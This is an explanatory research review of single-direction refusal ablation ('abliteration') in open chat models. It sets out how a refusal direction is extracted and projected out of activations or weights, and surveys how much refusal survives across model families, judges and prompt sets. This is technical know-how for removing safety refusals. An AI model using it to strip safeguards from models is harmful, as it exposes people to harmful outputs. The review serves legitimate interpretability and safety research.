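# Why removing a single refusal direction only partly works in some chat models

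## What single-direction refusal ablation is and what it claims

In single-direction refusal ablation, an experimenter looks for one direction in a chat model's activation space, removes the activations' component along it, and counts how many harmful requests the model still refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and reported that it stopped most refusals in 13 chat models with public weights. Later work found that in some models a large share of refusals remains after the same treatment.

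Residual refusal is the proportion of harmful test prompts that a model still refuses after ablation. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) measures it with a judge, a second model that labels each response as a refusal or not. "Abliteration" is the popular name for a permanent version of the procedure, which changes the model's weights.

### Refusal, the chat template and the residual stream

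After pretraining, a language model only continues text. It may well follow a question with another question, and it does not refuse harmful requests. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and add safety fine-tuning, which trains it to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones.

A user's request reaches the model inside a chat template, a fixed wrapper of special tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) that mark where the request ends and where the reply begins. The model processes the few template tokens after the request once it has processed the whole request, but before it starts to answer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) locates the decision to refuse at one of these tokens, the last one before the reply begins.

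At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The vector starts out as a numerical code for the token, and each layer adds two contributions to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other from a small feed-forward network (the MLP), which works on each position separately. Leaving out normalisation, a layer computes

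$$\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{\text{this and earlier positions}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}).$$

Layers pass information to one another only through this vector, so whatever turns a harmful request into a refusal has to appear in it at some point. In a typical chat model the vector has thousands of components. The experiment tests whether the part that matters for refusal lies along a single direction.

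### Finding the direction and removing it

To find a candidate, the experimenter runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x .$$

This is the difference-in-means direction. The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common, such as the template, and leaves what separates them, including any accidental differences in topic or phrasing.

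Reblitz-Richardson and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compare requests that the model refused with requests that it answered, instead of comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The two comparisons give somewhat different vectors when a model refuses some harmless requests and answers some harmful ones.

Directional ablation then works as follows. Let $r$ be the vector $d$ rescaled to length one. The dot product $r \cdot x$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends along $r$, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

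$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x).$$

In a two-dimensional example, the refusal direction is $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation is $x = (5, 2)$. The component of $x$ along $r$ is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 2 = 4.6$. Subtracting $4.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68)$ from $x$ leaves $x' = (2.24, -1.68)$, which has no component along $r$ because $0.6 \times 2.24 - 0.8 \times 1.68 = 0$. Along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, $x$ and $x'$ both have a component of 2.8. If a model had a second refusal signal along that direction, the ablation would leave it unchanged.

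Arditi and colleagues apply the subtraction at every layer and token position, using the same $r$ each time. If a later layer restores the signal along $r$, the next subtraction removes it again. They considered this equivalent to editing the weights to remove the component along $r$ from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, because a forward pass (one run of the model over a text) then produces nothing along $r$ to subtract.

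### The original experiments

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their developers had trained them for safety by fine-tuning on examples or by optimising towards preferred answers. For each model, the averages came from 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts.

Each combination of layer and template token after the request gives its own difference-in-means vector, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested these on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts. They chose the candidate whose removal lowered refusal the most, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it hardly changed the model's output on harmless ones. They also excluded candidates too close to the model's output vocabulary, because removing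 one of those might only stop the model from producing the first word of a stock apology. To save compute, they measured the probability of typical opening words of a refusal instead of generating full replies.

The vector was therefore selected by a search. The final test prompts did not overlap with the training or validation prompts, which guards against the possibility that the vector only fits the prompts used to select it. But a search can still select a poor vector. The paper acknowledges in its limitations that the extraction method is probably not optimal, and describes the work as more of an "existence proof" than a careful study of how to find the direction.

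The removal test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Arditi and colleagues scored each reply in two ways. A phrase search checked for wording typical of refusals, and a judge model, Llama Guard 2, classified the reply as safe or unsafe. For Llama-3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share judged safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15. At least 14 of the 100 replies were therefore judged safe despite containing no refusal phrase. An example from the larger Llama-3 model shows how this happens. Asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the edited model said it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round, so whether this counts as a surviving refusal depends on the scoring rule.

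Removing the refusal direction lowered refusal across all the models, but in a second test it worked far less well on Llama-2 models with their default system prompt.

To test the reverse effect, Arditi and colleagues took 100 harmless instructions and added the difference vector to the residual stream, this time only at the layer it came from. Models that had answered such instructions began to refuse them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

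Removing and adding a direction are together the usual evidence for mediation, the claim that a behaviour passes through a representation. Arditi and colleagues concluded from these tests that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later used the two tests to define a refusal direction. Adding more of it must make refusal steadily more probable, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful prompts that it used to refuse while its behaviour on harmless prompts stays normal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses both tests as a routine check on an extracted direction before using it for anything else.

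Two kinds of evidence suggest that ablation does not remove refusals mainly by damaging the model in general. First, the edited models lost less than one per cent on average on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, although accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell in all 13. Second, removing random directions does not usually have the same effect. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing as many as ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged. But in the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B, random ablation raised the share of harmful prompts that got a compliant answer from 0.22 to 0.45, so some of the drop in refusal in a small model may come from general damage.

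The edited model can still write the words of a refusal. When Arditi and colleagues asked the edited Llama-3 8B to repeat one of its own stock refusals word for word, it did so, although it had stopped using that sentence to answer harmful requests.

What the direction represents is less clear. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a label for what the vector does, and they allow that it might represent harm or danger instead. One of their observations suggests this. Base models, which have had no chat training and did not refuse, showed the direction strongly on harmful prompts and weakly on harmless ones, much as the chat models did. Reblitz-Richardson studied a related question in OLMo-3 7B, whose developer publishes checkpoints from the whole course of training, and found at best a weak precursor in the base model. A refusal direction extracted separately from the base model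 had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the final one (1 would mean the same direction, and two unrelated directions would score about 0.012). Both findings can be right, because the first comes from projecting a base model's activations onto the chat model's direction and the second from comparing two directions. If the vector mostly carries an assessment of harm, however, removing it should stop refusals that rest on harm and leave other refusals alone.

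The removal result held up in OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson reports that ablation lowered the model's refusal rate from 0.25 to 0.00 and left its moral judgments almost unchanged. But ablation has much less refusal to remove in a model that starts by refusing a quarter of the test prompts than in one that refuses 95 in 100, so a final rate of zero is less impressive here.

### Three claims in one phrase

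The claim that "a single direction mediates refusal" can mean at least three things. If a model still refuses a third of harmful prompts after ablation, that result has different implications for each meaning.

The suppression claim is that removing one direction stops most refusals. The removal test measures this, but nobody has set how many refusals count as "most".

The uniqueness claim is that no other direction would do the same job. The word "single" suggests this, but the 2024 experiments did not establish it. Choosing the best of many candidates does not show that the others would have failed, and Wollschläger and colleagues have since found several independent directions that each mediate refusal. But as Young points out, even if refusal is represented in many dimensions, it does not follow that one must remove several directions to stop it.

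The strongest version, the bottleneck claim, is that every refusal passes through the direction. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the 2024 post that previewed the paper, states this most openly. It proposes that many kinds of harmful request converge on one intermediate "should refuse" feature, which then leads to refusal. From this it predicts that erasing the feature would block refusal and that injecting it would induce refusal, and it reports that both predictions held.

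Both predictions can come true without a bottleneck, and a toy case shows where the inference is weak. Suppose a model has two refusal signals on two different directions, and harmful prompts activate both. If the model refuses only when both are present, deleting either one stops every refusal. The suppression claim and the bottleneck claim then hold for each direction, but the uniqueness claim is false. Now suppose that either signal is enough alone. The model still refuses after one is deleted, yet adding that one to a harmless prompt also produces a refusal. A direction can thus pass the addition test perfectly even if most refusals can happen without it, so only removal tests whether the direction is necessary.

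Even a small partial failure contradicts the bottleneck claim. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts before ablation and 30 afterwards. Refusals fell by 65, so a weaker form of the suppression claim survives. But the bottleneck claim is false for this model, because it still refused 30 prompts when its activations had no component along $r$. If 80 refusals remained instead of 30, the suppression claim would fail too. Neither result would affect the uniqueness claim, because one direction's failure to stop refusal doesn't show whether another would succeed.

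The bottleneck claim also needs a stated scope, since models decline requests for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, derived a direction from safety refusals and ablated it. Safety refusals fell sharply, but refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 remained on requests that were incomplete or ambiguous, that asked for something the model cannot do, or that treated it as a person. This rules out a single bottleneck for every kind of refusal, but it does not affect the narrower claim about harmful requests, which is the one Arditi and colleagues tested.

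If a model still refuses after the edit, that is evidence only against the vector that the experimenter removed, and only if the edit fully removed it and the judge labelled the reply correctly. The bottleneck might still be another single direction that the averaging missed because of the prompts used. Joad and colleagues' results hint at this, since one direction estimated from a mixture of all their refusal categories suppressed refusal broadly across categories and models. A residual refusal rate of 30 per cent therefore doesn't establish that refusal has several dimensions, because the estimate may be poor or the edit may have left part of the direction in place.

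## How much refusal remains, by model family and size

Published refusal rates after single-direction ablation range from 1 per cent of replies in the original test of Llama-3 8B to 90 per cent in a 2026 test of Gemma-4-31B. Part of that spread reflects real differences between models, and the rest comes from differences between studies in the prompts, the scoring rule and how the model was edited.

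### What counts as a surviving refusal

For a set of $n$ harmful prompts, let $b_i = 1$ if the unedited model refuses prompt $i$, and $a_i = 1$ if the edited model refuses it. Otherwise each is 0. Then

$$\text{residual refusal} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \text{refusal retention} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

Retention is the share of a model's original refusals that remain after the edit, so it accounts for some models refusing less to begin with. Suppose one model refuses 50 of 100 prompts before the edit and 40 of the same 100 afterwards, while another goes from 90 to 45. The second model has higher residual refusal (45 per cent against 40) but lower retention (50 per cent against 80).

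Papers usually publish the two refusal rates and not the overlap between them. The rates still put limits on retention. If $B$ is the refusal rate before the edit and $A$ the rate after it, then

$$\frac{A-(1-B)}{B} \;\le\; \text{retention} \;\le\; \frac{A}{B}.$$

Retention reaches the upper limit if the edited model refuses nothing that the original answered. It reaches the lower limit if the edited model refuses everything that the original answered, which is unlikely in practice. (Where the lower limit comes out negative, it is simply zero.)

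Replies that aren't refusals are not always harmful. Young sorted replies into broken output, refusal and compliance, and had two other classifiers judge whether the content was harmful. Among replies from edited models that the main judge, WildGuard, did not label as refusals, one classifier found 75.1 per cent harmful, while WildGuard's own harm label gave 55.8 per cent. So roughly 25 to 44 per cent of these replies were not harmful, depending on the classifier. Some models give useless answers, and others keep their answers safe without declining.

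Answers with disclaimers are harder to classify. An edited model may comply at length and then tell the user not to try this, or say that it can't endorse the activity. A phrase search often counts such a reply as a refusal, while WildGuard tends to label it as compliance.

A model so damaged that it writes gibberish could score zero residual refusal without having become compliant. Young checked automatically for empty and repetitive text and found it in at most 0.6 per cent of replies from any model in the main comparison, so gibberish does not explain the low refusal rates there. Truncation is a bigger concern, because about two thirds of the non-refusing replies from edited models hit the 512-token limit, and the judges never saw how those answers would have ended.

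### The Llama-2 system prompt

The first large partial failure appeared in the original 2024 paper. Arditi and colleagues applied the permanent weight edit to three Llama-2 and three Qwen chat models and tested them on HarmBench, a public benchmark with 159 standard harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of replies that HarmBench's classifier labels as doing what the request asked. HarmBench's rules call for each model's default system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. Arditi and colleagues tested the models with and without it, because anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

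| Model | Unedited, with system prompt (%) | Edited, with system prompt (%) | Edited, without system prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The edited Llama-2 70B was almost as safe as the unedited model when it had its system prompt, but gave harmful answers to most requests without it. The Qwen models gave harmful answers to about 74 to 85 per cent of requests, with or without a system prompt.

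Llama-2's default prompt spells out safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal, but Arditi and colleagues concluded in an appendix that the content of the prompt does not explain the gap on its own. They suggest that the two families may differ in how they respond to system-level instructions in general.

The edit was identical in both conditions, which matters for the bottleneck claim because whatever kept Llama-2 70B safe with the system prompt present did not depend on writing the removed direction to the residual stream. The prompt might trigger refusals by another route, or it might lead the model to give a harmless answer instead of declining. Attack success can't separate these possibilities because it counts both kinds of reply as failures, so the 95.6 per cent failure rate should not be read as the rate of remaining refusal.

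Without the system prompt, the two larger Llama-2 models still trail the Qwen models by 12 to 18 points. The families also differ in training, as Llama-2's developers used preference optimisation and Qwen's used fine-tuning on examples.

### Five pairs of older and newer models

Young's comparison covers more recent models and scores refusal directly. Young tested a claim by the developer of a refusal-removal tool that removing directions works well on older models but increasingly fails on new ones. The comparison uses five pairs of models, each with an earlier and a later release from the same model developer. In the four main pairs, the models have 22 to 32 billion parameters and were released 9 to 23 months apart. The fifth is a smaller Qwen pair, with 7 and 4 billion parameters, released 17 months apart.

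Every model gave one reply to each of the same 972 harmful prompts. Of these, 772 came from four public test sets (JailbreakBench, XSTest, StrongREJECT and HarmBench), and the other 200 were requests for malicious code from a collection Young had compiled. The models always chose the most probable next token, with any reasoning mode switched off. WildGuard labelled each reply as a refusal or not.

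Young tested several kinds of edit, but only the difference-in-means edit bears directly on the 2024 claim, and it still differs from Arditi and colleagues' procedure. An automated search chose the direction and how much of it to remove in different parts of the network. The search aimed to minimize refusals on a separate set of prompts, under a limit on how far the edit could shift the model's predictions on harmless requests. The edit changed fewer of the matrices that write to the residual stream than the original method did, and it could leave part of the component in place.

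The rates measure how much refusal remained after one constrained edit, so a refusal that survived it might not survive complete removal of the direction. Young describes the remaining refusal as an upper bound, and other edits left far less refusal in several of the same models.

| Model | Refusal before (%) | Refusal after (%) | Limits on retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 32–62 |
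| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 71–83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 70–84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 89–100 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 20–40 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 62–81 |
| Mistral Small 2409 (22B) | 55.7 | 32.8 | 0–59 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 73.6 | 28.5 | 3–39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 20.6 | 0–29 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 | 54.6 | 49–62 |

The refusal rates in the table are Young's, and the limits on retention follow from them by the formula given earlier.

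The OLMo pair gives the clearest contrast. Both models refused about 84 per cent of the prompts before the edit. After it, the older model refused a third of them and the newer model more than two thirds. Their retention ranges don't overlap, so the newer model kept a larger share of its original refusals regardless of which prompts each model refused.

Mistral Small showed the opposite pattern. The newer release's refusal rate was 17.9 points higher than its predecessor's before the edit and 4.3 points lower after it. The 4.3-point difference loses statistical significance once Young leaves out the 44 prompts that also appear, exactly or nearly, in the data set used for the search. Still, the edit lowered the newer model's refusal rate by 45 points and the older one's by 23.

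The edit had only a modest effect on the older of the two Gemma models. On Gemma-4-31B, the search found nothing within its limit that lowered refusal, so the 90 per cent figure comes from an edit that didn't work.

At least half of the ten models still refused more than half of the prompts after this edit. Taken at face value, these rates contradict the claim that the edit strongly suppresses refusal in those models. They contradict the bottleneck claim less directly, because in a model that kept part of the direction, the remaining refusals may still have passed through it.

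This table supports the claim about newer models more strongly than the study as a whole does. In four of the five pairs, the newer model had higher residual refusal and a retention range wholly above the older model's. But when Young averaged over difference-in-means and the related edits that remove directions, retention rose from the older model to the newer one by 43.4 points in the OLMo pair and 13.5 in the small Qwen pair. In the other three pairs, it changed by less than 7 points in either direction. Much of the apparent trend is therefore specific to the edit in this table.

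### How the measure changes the verdict

The gap between the larger Qwen models is about half as large once their refusal rates before the edit are taken into account. After the edit, Qwen3.8-27B's refusal rate was 26.9 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-32B's, with 278 prompts refused only by the newer model and 17 only by the older one. Before the edit, the gap was 13.1 points. Young puts the increase at 13.7 points (the published rates give 13.8 because of rounding).

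Whether the remaining refusals show greater resistance in the newer model depends on the measure. The newer model kept at least 71 per cent of its refusals and the older one at most 62 per cent, which suggests that the newer one is more resistant. But the edit was almost equally effective on both when measured by the odds of refusal, which are the number of refusals for each reply that isn't one. It lowered the odds from 3.3 to 0.9 in the older model, a factor of 3.7, and from 8.9 to 2.9 in the newer one, a factor of 3.1.

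Young reports baseline-adjusted results on both the percentage-point and log-odds scales, and the two had opposite signs in 3 of 21 comparisons. The scales disagree because refusal rates bunch up near 0 and 100 per cent. If an edit weakens the underlying tendency to refuse by the same amount in two models, the refusal rate will fall less in the model that starts closer to 100 per cent. Nobody has shown which scale matches how refusal works inside these models.

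#### Chance in the search

The automated search uses random draws, so each run produces a different edit. Young repeated it with a second random seed for the two small Qwen models, using five methods on each. Residual refusal changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. With one method, the newer model refused 14.2 points more than the older one on the first run, but no more than the older one on the second.

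From these repeats Young estimated a standard deviation of 9.2 points for a single edited model. The difference between two independently edited models then has a standard deviation of

$$9.2 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 12.9 \text{ points}$$

before rounding, and Young treats gaps of more than twice that, 25.9 points, as larger than run-to-run noise. For the difference-in-means edit, the OLMo gap of 34.8 points passes and the Qwen gap of 26.9 barely does. The Gemma and Mistral gaps do not. Once the gap between the unedited Qwen models comes off, the remaining 13.7 points fall well within the noise, while OLMo's remaining 34.0 still stand out.

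Even the OLMo result depends on an assumption about noise, because Young ran each search in the four main pairs only once and borrowed the noise estimate from models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.4 to 16.1 points, and at the top of that interval the threshold would be about 45 points. Young also tried a version of the estimate in which chance matters more when a model refuses about half of the prompts than when it refuses nearly all or none. With that version, neither the Qwen nor the OLMo gap for difference-in-means passes the threshold. The ten repeats fit the two versions about equally well.

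#### Where the prompts come from

Before editing, the newer Qwen model refused 13.1 points more than the older one on average. The gap was 5.3 points on the public prompts and 43.2 points on the malicious-code prompts, so a test using only public prompts would have shown little difference to subtract.

Whether the newer Gemma refuses more than the older one after editing depends on the set of prompts. Averaged over difference-in-means and two related edits, the newer model's refusal rate was 6.8 percentage points lower on the public prompts but 49.3 points higher on the code prompts. The newer OLMo had a higher rate than the older one on both sets, by 45.2 points on the public prompts and 4.8 on the code prompts. The 4.8-point figure may understate the difference, because many edited models refused none of the code prompts and a rate can't fall below zero.

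Neither source of prompts is neutral. Young compiled the code collection, which supplied about a fifth of the prompts and about half of the average difference between the unedited models in the four main pairs. All four public sets came out before the oldest of the ten models, so developers could have trained any of them on these prompts or close paraphrases. Such training would raise refusal on the test without making refusal in general harder to remove.

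#### Phrase searches and judges

Some studies count refusals by searching for typical phrases, a method that becomes less reliable after a model is edited. Young compared a search for 33 such phrases with WildGuard on the same full replies and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. In the four main pairs, it was 0.73 for the unedited models and 0.40 for the edited ones.

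The phrase search and WildGuard disagreed on 8 per cent of replies from unedited models and 28 per cent of replies from the 42 edited models in the study's main set. Each counted some replies as refusals that the other did not, so the gap between their overall refusal rates was much smaller. For the edited models, the phrase search counted 39.9 per cent of replies as refusals and WildGuard counted 31.5 per cent.

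Long answers account for most of the gap between the phrase search and WildGuard. When a reply finished before the 512-token limit, the two refusal rates were about the same. When the limit cut it off, the phrase search found refusals in 29.1 per cent of cases and WildGuard in about 11 per cent. Young attributes this difference to disclaimers and safety remarks late in answers that otherwise comply. Searching only the first 100 tokens removed the average gap, but the two rates still differed by 7 points for a typical model, with the phrase search higher for some models and lower for others.

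Which model appears more resistant to the edit can change with the prompts and scoring method. The search that chose each edit counted refusal phrases in responses to 100 development prompts. By that count, the edited Qwen2.5-32B still refused 89 prompts and the edited Qwen3.8-27B refused 47. On the 972 test prompts, scored with WildGuard, the refusal rate was 47.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B and 74.3 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B. Because both the prompts and the scoring changed, the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the reversal.

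The judge, WildGuard, is also imperfect. Young cites an earlier test in which agreement with human labels (kappa) was 0.37 for phrase matching and 0.61 for WildGuard. No one has validated WildGuard on edited models, and Young didn't have people check its labels. A second language-model judge agreed well with WildGuard on the edited models (kappa 0.82), but the two judges could share the same mistakes.

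Training data shared with the judge does not seem to explain the OLMo result. The same developer made the OLMo models and the judge, WildGuard, and some of the prompts used to train WildGuard also appear in the OLMo training data. But under the second judge, the increase in the newer OLMo, averaged over the edits that remove directions, shrank only from 36.9 to 32.3 points.

### Whether larger models keep more refusal

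Size affects how much a model refuses before any edit. *Willing but Unable* (2026) tested unedited code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on requests to introduce a common database vulnerability. They refused 0, 73 and 100 per cent of the time on prompts built around longer programs, and 7, 5 and 100 per cent of the time on prompts with short snippets. The 7-billion model therefore looks either strongly or barely safety-trained, depending on the prompts. An edit that brought all three models down to zero would have removed far more refusal from the largest model than from the smallest, which had almost none.

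Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) made the broadest comparison of the edit itself in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*. They applied one fixed procedure to 24 open models from ten developers, with between 0.6 billion and about a trillion parameters. They measured susceptibility, the number of points by which refusal fell, and concluded that it depends on the specific model, not on size. Young cites this result as consistent with the uneven pattern across the five pairs.

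In the reported examples, refusal fell by 22.8 points in Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and by 0.0 points in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion. Within the Qwen3 family, it fell by 38.9 points in the 8B model and by 1.4 points in the 14B model.

Size may still matter among smaller models. Hadetskyi and colleagues sorted their full list of models into high, partial and resistant tiers by how susceptible they were to the edit. None of the eight models below 10 billion parameters resisted it. Seven are in the high tier, including both small Llama-3.2 models, and the eighth, Qwen3-0.6B, refused too little before the edit to lose much. Of the 14 models between 12 and 400 billion parameters, only three are in the high tier and five are resistant. The two largest models are also in the high tier, so susceptibility doesn't fall steadily as models grow.

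Removing random directions from Qwen3 1.7B suggested that small models may also be easier to damage. In the 24-model study, scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed after the edit. This rules out gross damage, but any comparable edit could still have caused the same loss of refusal.

In two comparisons within a family and generation, larger models refused more often after the edit. In Young's data, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B refused similar shares of the prompts before the edit (72.1 and 76.8 per cent), but afterwards the smaller model refused 20.6 per cent and the larger one 47.4. That gap of 26.8 points is only just above Young's threshold for chance. Among the Llama-2 models without a system prompt, attack success was 79.9 per cent for the smallest and 61 to 63 per cent for the two larger ones. Attack success did not fall with size in the early Qwen models, where it was 74.8 per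 cent at both 7 and 14 billion parameters and 79.2 per cent at 72 billion.

The 24-model study also had a narrower aim than Arditi and colleagues' work. Hadetskyi and colleagues wanted to remove refusals about cybersecurity and keep the others. They estimated the direction by contrasting offensive requests with educational ones on the same topics, and they edited only a minority of each model's layers. Low susceptibility in their sense means that this partial, specialised edit changed little. They warn that it might reflect either real robustness or a model that doesn't represent the topic distinctly enough. They also note that other methods can remove refusal from models on which theirs had little effect, but those methods remove it across all topics.

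Their figures show how much refusal fell, not how much remained, so a model that rarely refused to begin with can't show a large reduction. They also counted refusals by matching 31 phrases, and Young found that this kind of measure agrees poorly with a judge once a model has been edited.

Prompt source had an even larger effect in Hadetskyi and colleagues' study than in Young's. The edit lowered Kimi K2's refusal rate from 100 to 7 per cent on cybersecurity requests they wrote, but only from 88 to 51 per cent on cybercrime requests from established benchmarks. They observed that edited models complied most readily with requests resembling those used to estimate the direction.

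The two studies nearly contradict each other on Mistral. Hadetskyi and colleagues describe the family as consistently resistant, and refusal in their 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small fell by less than one point. Young's difference-in-means edit reduced refusal in Mistral Small 3.2, a model of the same size, from 73.6 to 28.5 per cent, the second-lowest residual refusal in the table. The releases may not be identical, and the directions, edits and scoring all differed. Even so, Young's result means that Mistral models cannot be said to resist ablation in general.

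Hadetskyi and colleagues found that the type of safety training predicted susceptibility better than model size did. They describe models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, as consistently hard to edit, with reductions of 5 to 8 points. But they report a reduction of 38.9 points for Qwen3-8B, which they list as one of these models.

No study here varies size or training while holding everything else fixed. The newer model in Young's small pair is also the smaller one, so its higher residual refusal could come from its generation despite its size. Both newer Qwen models replace some of the usual attention layers with a different kind and can also process images. The Gemma and OLMo models use post-norm, a design that rescales each layer's output after its last weight matrix, so an ordinary weight edit can't fully remove a direction from these models. Training data and safety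 training also changed between releases. Even in the OLMo pair, where both models use post-norm and started at nearly the same refusal rate, the cause can't be isolated. More refusal remained in the newer release under this edit, but any of the changes between releases could be responsible.

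## When the estimate or the edit is at fault

Suppose that every refusal in a model really does depend on one direction. The model can still refuse after ablation if the experimenter removed a slightly different direction, or removed the right one incompletely. Let $u$ be the unit direction on which refusal depends and $r$ the unit direction that the experimenter estimated, with cosine similarity $c = u \cdot r$. Ablation turns a refusal signal of size $a$ along $u$ into

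$$a\,u - r\,(r\cdot a\,u) = a\,(u - c\,r),$$

which still has a component of $a(1-c^2)$ along $u$. A cosine of 0.9 leaves 19 per cent of the signal in place, and a cosine of 0.7 leaves 51 per cent.

Whether the rest is enough for a refusal depends on how strongly the model leaned towards refusing in the first place. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, measured this in chat models that take speech as input. They compared the model's scores for words that typically open a refusal with its scores for words that open a compliant answer, and called the difference the refusal margin. Ablating a direction at one layer lowered the margin by a similar amount in three models: 7.10 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 7.69 in Ultravox and 6.03 in DeSTA2.5. It turned 75 per cent of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10 per cent of Ultravox's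 and none of DeSTA2.5's. The margin had started at 6.85 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 13.12 in Ultravox and 8.18 in DeSTA2.5, and Foo and Lee suggest that the higher starting points may be part of the reason. (They can't be sure, because the starting margins and the reductions come from separate runs.)

### What else a mean difference contains

The mean difference is a sum, $d = s + t$, where $s$ is the part that drives refusal and $t$ is every other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as subject and phrasing. If $s$ and $t$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $d$ and $s$ is 0.71, and ablating $d$ leaves half of the refusal signal.

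Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, found that matching the subjects of the harmful and harmless sets gave worse directions on Qwen 3.5 2B, even though matching should shrink $t$ and give a better vector. Petrov compared 481 harmful prompts in nine categories with two harmless sets. One was written to cover the same subjects, with questions about defensive security to match the hacking requests, for example. The other had 400 general-purpose prompts with no control over subject. Directions from the general-purpose set stopped all ten test refusals when removed at any one of six layers. With the matched set, at least nine of the ten refusals survived in every reported test.

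The length of the difference vector should not matter, because ablation as defined earlier rescales $d$ to length one. A vector and a copy of it ten times shorter therefore give exactly the same edit. This conflicts with Petrov's explanation that removing the matched difference vector barely disturbed the residual stream because the vector was about ten times shorter. If Petrov's code skipped the rescaling, the edit was at fault, not the matched prompts.

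Another possible explanation is that a short difference is harder to estimate, because random variation between prompts makes up more of it. Or the matching may have cancelled some of the signal, if a harmless question about hacking activates part of the same representation as a harmful one. Petrov's geometric check doesn't show which explanation is right. It used 18 pairs of prompts on the same subject, one refused and one answered, and measured how much of the difference between them the extracted directions captured. The average was 68.9 per cent for the general-purpose directions and 60.2 per cent for a version of the matched ones, a small gap compared with the all-or-nothing difference in refusals. The experiment also covered only one small model and removed seven or nine directions at a time, so it is weak evidence about a single mean difference.

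Foo and Lee estimated a working refusal direction by pairing each of 588 harmful requests with a harmless one from the same domain. Ablating it lowered the refusal margin even on categories of harm that they had left out of the estimate. However, they had generated the harmless prompts from templates, while the harmful ones were phrased naturally, so the direction could also have picked up this difference in phrasing. When they replaced only the harmless prompts with natural ones from XSTest, many of which sound harmful but aren't, ablation lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's margin by 1.79 instead of 7.10.

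A contaminated vector can still work well. Foo and Lee also estimated a direction from typed versions of the same prompts, and its cosine similarity with the direction from speech was only 0.76. But ablating the typed-prompt direction while the model processed speech had 99 per cent of the effect of ablating the speech direction. The differences between the two vectors seem to have mattered little for refusal in that test. In the reverse test, which ablated the speech direction while the model processed typed prompts, the figure was 73 per cent.

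The sample of prompts also matters, though perhaps not much. *Does a single direction mediate refusal?* (Leung, 2026) reports an informal replication on Qwen2.5-1.5B in which ablating the refusal direction lowered refusal from 100 per cent to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 100. In a second run with a fresh sample of prompts, refusal after ablation was 12 per cent.

### Refusal as a direction plus an offset

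Directional ablation sets the component along $r$ to zero, which assumes that zero is where refusal is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that nothing justifies this assumption, since typical activations are often far from the origin. In their account, the strength of refusal in an activation $x$ is

$$\alpha(x) = r\cdot(x - x_0) = r\cdot x - r\cdot x_0,$$

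where $x_0$ is a reference activation, such as the average on harmless prompts. A function of this kind, a linear part plus a constant, is called affine. On this view, a model with no tendency to refuse has a component of $r \cdot x_0$ along the direction, and that need not be zero.

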